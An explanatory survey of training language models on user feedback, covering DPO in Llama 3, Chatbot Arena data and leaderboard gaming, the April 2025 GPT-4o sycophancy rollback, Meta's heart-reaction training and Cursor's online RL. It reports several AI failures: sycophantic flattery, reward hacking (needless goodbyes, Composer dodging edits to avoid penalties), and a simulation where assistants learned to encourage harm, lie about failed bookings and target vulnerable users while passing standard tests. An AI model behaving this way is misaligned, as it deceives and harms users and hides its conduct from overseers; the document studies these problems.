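*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that the team trained its reward model on all the comparisons, old and new. To train the assistant, the team replaced reinforcement learning with direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one without using a reward model. For DPO, they used mainly the latest batches of comparisons, because those came from models closest to the one in training. They also discarded near-ties, keeping only pairs in which the worker had called one answer "better"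 or "significantly better".

The prompts got harder after each round to target what the model still did badly. This keeps the comparisons informative but makes scores from different rounds hard to compare, as with the changing tests of Adversarial NLI. Meta describes the procedure but not how much each round contributed.

By this stage, models generated most of the fine-tuning data. The data from early rounds contained too many emojis, exclamation marks and apologies, so the team wrote rules to remove or rebalance them. Training the largest model on its own programming answers didn't help, and sometimes did harm, until the team ran the code and kept only solutions that passed the checks. About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first, and the model corrected them when given the error. For code, these automatic checks replaced some of the human judging, and they don't become less accurate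 as the answers improve.

Some recent developers prepare the pairs in advance. *Fixing It in Post* (2025) describes DPO on several different models using one existing public mixture. The mixture includes answers from the model it was built for, answers from other models, machine-written additions and pairs based on real users' conversations. Reusing it costs far less than running a new round, but the pairs stay the same whichever model is trained on them. According to the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), the developers of that Japanese model partly addressed this by building a separate set of pairs for each of its two sizes.

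### Chatbot Arena as a public loop

Chatbot Arena, which opened in 2023, collects comparisons from anyone who visits its website. It began as a project of the research group LMSYS, later became LMArena and is now called Arena. A visitor writes a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one of them, for a tie or for "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, and it counts only votes cast before the names appear.

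A statistical model converts the votes into a public ranking. It uses the same kind of formula as a reward model, but gives each assistant one score instead of scoring each answer. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) reported more than 240,000 votes and found that the votes agreed well with experts' judgments.

Like Dynabench, the Arena is a public website, but its visitors ask whatever they like and companies compete for the top places. The process repeats because the companies see many of the conversations, can use them to improve their models, and then submit the new versions to the same public. The organizers encourage this. LMArena tells visitors that their preferences have already changed how models are trained, and in its April 2026 policy Arena promises conversation data to companies that test unreleased models, to help them improve.

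#### Who receives the conversations

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined records of two million Arena comparisons for *The Leaderboard Illusion*. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the Arena. A company that runs its model on its own servers receives every prompt sent to that model. Developers whose models run elsewhere had to rely on public data or request a fifth of the conversations involving their models.

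They estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7% and 41 fully open ones received 8.9%. Entering more versions brings in more data. When Cohere increased its test versions from one to three, its share of the prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

In its reply, Arena put the share of open models at 40.9% and objected to a figure of 8.8% that left out models such as Llama. The dispute is mostly about definitions, since the paper's two groups of open models add up to 38.6%. Arena also says that it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience, and that any developer may submit as many versions as the site has room for.

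#### Training on Arena data

To measure the effect of training on Arena data, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a Cohere model with 7 billion parameters. Each copy received the same amount of training, but the share of examples from the Arena was 0%, 30% or 70%. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena visitors. GPT-4o chose between each copy's answer and one from Llama 3.1 8B. As an independent test, they used MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on school and professional subjects.

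| Share of Arena data in training | Wins on ArenaHard | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Training on Arena data more than doubled the win rate on Arena prompts but did not improve MMLU scores. Returns again diminished, as raising the share of Arena data in the training mixture from 0 to 30% added 19.2 points to the win rate, while raising it from 30% to 70% added only 7.2.

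Singh and colleagues see a danger of overfitting, in which models learn the habits of Arena visitors and little else. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% were repeated word for word the next month. But prompts also change over the longer term, so a company needs recent data as well as a lot of it. The share of prompts in Russian, for instance, rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024.

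Arena rejected the paper's headline figure, a relative gain of 112% (from 23.5% to 49.9%). It replied that ArenaHard is a fixed test judged by a machine, so the result is not evidence about a ranking based on fresh human votes. The objection is fair. Singh and colleagues chose ArenaHard because its rankings have a 98.6% correlation with the Arena's, but a correlation across ordinary models may not hold for one trained specifically on Arena prompts.

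The MMLU result is also weaker evidence of overfitting than it looks, because there is little reason to expect training on open-ended conversation to improve multiple-choice answers, and a drop of one or two points could be chance. A conversation test with human judges and prompts from a different group of users would have been more informative. The experiment also used a single round of training on examples, with no reward model, so it measured the value of the conversations as training data, not the value of repeatedly collecting conversations and retraining.

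#### Choosing the version that voters like

A company can use the Arena without training on its data, by testing many versions of a model privately and releasing the one with the highest score. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private versions from Meta before Llama 4. They also submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models scored between them.

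Arena answered that the margins of error on those two scores overlap. Its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, also criticizes a simulation in the paper that showed a gain of about 100 points from testing 20 versions. The size of that gain depended on how much random variation the researchers assumed. In Arena's own simulation, picking the best of 50 identical versions after 3,000 votes gained only about 11 points, and that advantage disappears as new votes come in.

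Arena is probably right that luck plays a small part. But if the versions really differ, the company keeps the one that Arena voters like best, which Arena considers a legitimate use of the site. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison objected that the organizers avoided this point in an early reply. He argued that the site rewards companies for gaming it if they can test dozens of versions and hide all the scores but one.

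In April 2025, Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick on the Arena that differed from the one it released. Willison (2025) quotes the organizers' statement that Meta should have made clear that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The organizers added the released version to the Arena, published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, and changed their rules.

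## Assistants trained on their users' ratings and replies

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because the model flattered users. OpenAI had trained the update partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. Such ratings cost much less than paying people to compare answers, and they come from people with real questions. But users give them right after reading an answer, when they may not yet know whether it was correct or good for them.

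### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI published two accounts of what happened. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a few days later, gives a fuller explanation.

OpenAI trains its updates with several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). Besides complimenting users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged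 them to act on impulse.

OpenAI calls this an early assessment and says only that the ratings "likely" amplified the shift. It did not publish a comparison of versions trained with and without the ratings, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the shift they caused.

The usual checks before release did not stop the update. Automatic tests of the model's behaviour looked good, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. None of the tests used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' positive response. The A/B test was poorly suited to catching sycophancy because it relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, which the training had rewarded the model for getting.

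The release began on April 24 and reached everyone the next day. On Sunday, April 27, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, which reduced the worst of the behaviour. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy to its release process and said behaviour problems could now block a release even when A/B results were good. It also planned a trial phase for volunteers, more weight on hands-on testing, and training that would "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". The two accounts give no results for these changes.

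### Training on heart reactions

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that differed only in how much weight their training gave to users' approval, then tested all three on the public. OpenAI's accounts include no such comparison.

The training signal was the heart that users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach to a message. Only about one message in a thousand gets one. The team chose hearts partly because they correlated with people returning to the chatbot. A share of hearts ten percentage points higher on a person's first day was associated with 8% higher odds of still using the chatbot in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up ratings. This is a correlation, and people who already enjoy a chatbot may give more hearts.

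The team trained a reward model on a million messages to estimate the probability that an answer would get a heart. Two other reward models, based on paid annotators' judgments, scored helpfulness and safety. To check the heart model, the team used it to score ten earlier chatbots that had not trained on hearts. Its scores correlated at 0.95 with the changes in hearts those chatbots had received from the public.

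In the live trial, each version answered at least a million prompts.

| | No weight on hearts | Moderate weight (0.1) | High weight (0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in the helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase is small in absolute terms, from about 100 hearts per 100,000 messages to 128. The margin of error for the moderate version runs from about 1% to 19%, which is probably too narrow because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, even though one person can send many.

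The last row of the table shows a case of reward hacking, in which a model raises its score in a way its developers did not intend. People often leave a heart as they end a conversation, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one. The trained models therefore said goodbye more often and asked about half as many follow-up questions. When one user typed gibberish, the high-weight version repeatedly said goodbye.

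Han and colleagues also found that the models' tone became more cheerful. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where a pleasing answer is not necessarily a good one. The heart model sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, and the team relied on the safety model to compensate. The moderate version gained hearts and lost fairly little helpfulness, but tripling the weight tripled the gain and quadrupled the loss. The trial covered one round, so it doesn't show what would happen if Meta collected hearts for the more cheerful model and trained on those.

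### Learning from the next message

Users' next messages often show developers what was good about an answer, which a heart reaction doesn't, and they are far more common. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* used GPT-4o to sort users' messages in WildChat, a collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT.

| Kind of message | Share |
|---|---|
| First request in a conversation | 27.1% |
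| New request | 40.4% |
| Another attempt, with feedback or clarification | 26.5% |
| The same request repeated | 4.8% |
| Praise | 1.3% |

Messages with feedback were about 21 times as common as praise, so training only on approval leaves out nearly all of them. After the fifth turn of a conversation, these messages made up 83% of what users wrote.

#### Comparing an answer with what the user said about it

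The example of the user who wanted a yes or no about whether water is wet comes from Kleine Buening and colleagues. Their method gives each piece of an answer a value based on how much the user's next message changes its probability. They split each conversation into overlapping sets of three: the conversation up to the latest request, the model's answer, and the user's next message. They then add that next message to the prompt, labelled as a future message that should guide the answer.

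Suppose a user asks for an email and then asks for a formal tone, and the probability of "Hey" falls from 40% to 10% once the model has seen the second message. The value of "Hey" is then log(0.1/0.4) = −1.39, and training makes it less likely in similar emails. A piece whose probability rose from 20% to 30% would get +0.41. Models can often correct an answer once someone points out the problem, and the method relies on this. Training is meant to make them give the corrected answer the first time.

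An unrelated next message hardly changes the model. If the user follows the email with "What is 27*4?", the two sets of probabilities are almost the same. Developers therefore don't need a separate model to find the feedback first.

The training data came from WildFeedback, about 20,000 WildChat conversations selected because they contain signs of feedback. Roughly 6,000 had no second user message, and the other 14,000 gave about 50,000 sets of three. Kleine Buening and colleagues also trained on 14,000 random WildChat conversations to see how much the selection mattered. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. IFEval tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, and MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU.

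| Test | Before | After selected conversations | After random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| ArenaHard-v2, hard prompts | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| ArenaHard-v2, creative writing | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

These tests are independent of the conversations, so the small gains are encouraging, but the gains varied by model. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval and lost 1.2 on ArenaHard's hard prompts, while two versions of another model, Olmo 3, gained at most 1.8 points on any test.

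The gains did not come from copying the stored answers. When the team trained Qwen3-4B to imitate them, its AlpacaEval score fell from 37.9 to 18.9. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 had written those answers, and users had expressed some dissatisfaction in more than half of the conversations. In a live loop, users would be complaining about the model's own answers, which should make the complaints more useful, but the team did not test that.

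The team did update a model continuously in a smaller experiment with simulated users. One user preferred short, casual summaries. A judge preferred the trained model's summaries to the original's over 85% of the time after 50 interactions, and over 95% after 200. When the user's preferences reversed, the model soon adapted. Another model learned three compatible preferences in turn, over 1,500 interactions, without losing the earlier ones. In both cases the same language model played the user and judged the answers, so real people might have noticed less of a difference. *Hypotheses-Guided Self Distillation for Continual Personalization* (2026) extends the method by keeping an explicit list of guesses about what the user prefers.

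Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that their method can't distinguish a helpful correction from an attempt to push the model towards unsafe behaviour. The filters tested on BlenderBot 3's bad-faith users addressed a similar problem.

#### Rewriting answers and guessing what a user would like

*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* describes two other methods, which researchers at Meta and Johns Hopkins University tested on Llama 3.1 8B. In the first, the model uses the user's follow-up message to rewrite an unsatisfactory answer, and is then trained with DPO to prefer the rewrite. The second method also works for requests that received no feedback. The model summarizes a user's past conversations as a "persona", such as someone who likes statistics, and writes 64 answers to a new request. A reward model given the persona picks the best and worst answers for DPO.

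Each method had a control that left out the information about the user. The first column below shows how often OpenAI's o3, judging as the user would, preferred the new answer to ChatGPT's original. The AlpacaEval figures are adjusted for answer length.

| Training | Preferred to ChatGPT's answer | AlpacaEval 2.0 | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5% | 20.9% | 21.3 |
| Rewrites without the user's feedback | 46.3% | 34.7% | 50.0 |
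| Rewrites with the user's feedback | 52.0% | 35.2% | 51.2 |
| Rewards without the persona | 47.9% | 77.0% | 64.4 |
| Rewards with the persona | 51.3% | 77.9% | 64.3 |

Most of the improvement came from the extra training itself. On the two independent tests, the users' feedback added about one point and the persona almost nothing. The benefit was larger, 5.7 and 3.4 points, when the judge took the individual user into account. In a small human study, ten people preferred the two trained models to the original Llama 73% and 74% of the time, but the reported comparison did not include the controls. This is fair evidence that follow-up messages help a model suit particular people, but weak evidence that they make it better in general.

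The data was also less natural than the title suggests. To avoid training on ChatGPT's output, the researchers kept the users' messages but replaced ChatGPT's answers with new ones written by Llama. Some of the users' complaints may therefore not fit the answers they follow.

Using a reward model to discard poor rewrites and low-quality prompts raised the gain in the user-based test from 2.5 points to 23.4. Conversations from 1,268 users also trained a better model than the same amount of data from ten users. A loop that depends on a few very active people could therefore improve the model little, even if it produces plenty of data.

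### Products that retrain within hours

Cursor has taken frequent retraining further than the chatbot projects. The figures here are the company's own, from its live products.

Cursor's autocomplete model, Tab, handles more than 400 million requests a day and has a training cycle of 1.5 to 2 hours. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain that speed matters because their training method estimates how to improve a model from that model's own behaviour. Suggestions stored before an update came from the previous version, so the company needs new ones after each update.

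The model must also learn when to suggest nothing. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing scores zero. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

A suggestion with a 40% chance of being accepted has an expected reward of +0.15, and one with a 10% chance has an expected reward of −0.15, so the model does best by making no suggestion when the chance is below 25%. The actual formula also accounts for suggestion length and jumps to other parts of the code.

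The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes over the same kind of use, the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), and the main benefit was fewer unwanted suggestions.

Cursor updates its coding agent, Composer, as often as every five hours. In the A/B test that showed fewer dissatisfied messages, Jackson and colleagues also found that the share of the agent's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28% and response times fell by 10.3%. The gains are modest, and the published figures don't show how much each update contributed or whether later updates added less.

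Besides making invalid tool requests, Composer learned to avoid penalties by asking clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it could not lose points for code it hadn't written. The team noticed that the number of edits was falling and changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to get away with in a live product, because users who want to finish their work will object. That is plausible for code, which often fails visibly when it's wrong. Users' objections give less protection against tricks they enjoy, such as flattery, or can't see.

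### Users who reward harmful answers

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, simulated a training loop in which some users sincerely approve of bad answers. In each round, Llama 3 8B talked to users played by other language models, which gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the team retrained the assistant on these ratings. They used KTO, which learns from single answers marked good or bad and doesn't need pairs of answers to compare. They repeated the rounds until the ratings stopped rising.

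| Situation | What the assistant learned to do |
|---|---|
| A user in a therapy-style chat is tempted by drugs, theft or violence | Encourage it |
| A booking tool fails, which the user can't see | Say the booking succeeded, or talk the user out of it |
| A user is unsure about trying something harmful | Leave out the drawbacks |
| A user asks a politically loaded question | Agree, however extreme the view |

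The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, although the model had safety training and at first behaved well in most situations. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also developed it.

In this first experiment, every simulated user rewarded the harmful answers. In a later version of the therapy setting, only 2% of users did, while the others rewarded sensible advice. The assistant learned to recognize the 2% from their background descriptions and gave harmful answers only to them. Many of these descriptions hinted that the person was gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the result held without such hints.

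Behaviour aimed at so few people is hard to detect. After training in which 2% of users were vulnerable, the model scored the same as the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. An average over all users would also look fine, because 98% of them received good advice.

Williams and colleagues wrote the rules that made some users reward harm, so the experiment shows what this kind of training can do if such users exist, but not how common they are. The researchers also call the setting about risky choices unrealistic.

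#### Evidence from real ratings

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for real conversations that might leave people with false beliefs or lead them to hand over moral judgments and personal decisions to the assistant. Among 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude, fewer than one in a thousand carried a severe risk of distorting the user's view of reality. But in a separate sample of rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk of any of these kinds got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the baseline.

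Users can rate a response before they come to regret using it. Some users who sent personal messages drafted by Claude later told it things like "it wasn't me", but any thumbs-up they had given the draft would still count as approval.

These results support the simulation's assumption that some people approve of answers that may harm them. They don't show that training on the ratings made Claude worse. Sharma and colleagues also point out that some people may really want to hand over decisions, and that users who leave ratings may differ from those who don't.

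#### Safeguards

Williams and colleagues tried two protections in their simulation. The first was to mix ordinary safety examples into every round. Even when these made up 75% of the data, the model in the therapy setting remained nearly as harmful. But its scores on the standard tests improved, so a developer relying on those tests might have thought the problem was solved.

The second was to have GPT-4o-mini read each conversation and remove harmful ones before training. This helped in several settings, but none of the four versions tested was clearly the best. With the filter, the booking assistant stopped lying about failed bookings but instead learned to discourage people from booking at all, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter had trouble recognizing this as harmful. In the therapy and political settings, it caught most harmful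 conversations, but the model still became harmful by learning from the borderline ones that got through.

Adding a reward model for good conduct, as Meta did, doesn't fully solve the problem either. When Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, it sometimes gave a higher score to the answer that was riskier for the user. Han and colleagues suggest a stricter rule, which they had not yet tried, that would reward an answer for its predicted hearts only if it also scored well for helpfulness. This would probably stop needless goodbyes, but it depends on whether the helpfulness model can detect manipulation.

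The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes most proposed training methods against manipulation as having mixed success or needing cumbersome tests. Rewarding only true answers requires developers to define truth, and can favour deception that is harder to detect. Training for users' wellbeing requires developers to choose between what people want now and what they would want after reflection. OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction faces this difficulty, as well as the practical one of predicting that satisfaction. Han and colleagues found that a signal such as whether people return is much harder to predict from a single answer than whether they will react with a heart.

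### Simulated users

Developers increasingly use language models to simulate users when training agents, because real conversations are slow and expensive to collect. This practice is common for customer-service agents, which have to ask questions, use tools and respond to new information over many turns.

Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction*, used simulated users' reactions much as other projects use real replies. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives one reward at the end, so every step of a failed conversation is penalized equally. Their method adds credit for the steps just before the user confirms something or supplies information the agent asked for, and subtracts it for the steps before an objection. Average success over nine sets of tasks rose from 34.7% to 40.6% for a model with 8 billion parameters and from 42.5% to 52.7% for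 one with 14 billion. Most of the gain came from telecom support. The smaller model lost its telecom gain when credit was assigned at random, so the content of the reactions mattered. But the method relied on the simulator privately labelling each of its own reactions, which real users don't do.

Simulated users are often easier to satisfy than real ones. Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) found in *MIMESIS* that an agent built on GPT-5.5 completed 63.6% of customer-service tasks with real people and 82% to 84% when leading assistant models played the customer. Those models are polite and explicit, while people leave things out, change their minds or ignore questions. Jackson and colleagues cite this kind of mismatch as a reason for training Composer on live use.

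Phan and colleagues trained a user simulator on human conversations and on people's explanations of why they had written each message. They also taught it 13 awkward habits, such as gradually changing the requirements. Agents trained with this simulator did better than agents trained with GPT-5.5 when tested with each of nine other simulated users. The comparison did not include real customers.

Simulation also makes it easy to run a loop for hundreds of rounds. In one of Kongsilp's experiments, a small shopping model retrained every night for a year on the attempts that it had itself labelled successful, based on the simulated shopper's responses. Its average score over five runs rose from 15 to 52 in about six days, fell back to 15 by day 14 and ended the year at 5. In a single run where the model learned only from purchases that actually matched the request, the score reached 64 within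 two weeks and never dropped below 55 after that. The decline therefore came from the choice of attempts the model learned from, rather than from nightly retraining itself.

Kongsilp also used a separate model to interpret what the shopper wrote. With an early version, in three of five runs the shopping model almost stopped buying anything after the first night, because it had learned from between one and three failures for which the shopper had politely said thanks. A later version first checked whether the message judged the result at all. It mistook 1.0% of polite complaints and farewells for success, down from 15.8%, but it recognized 59% of genuine acceptances, down from 70%.
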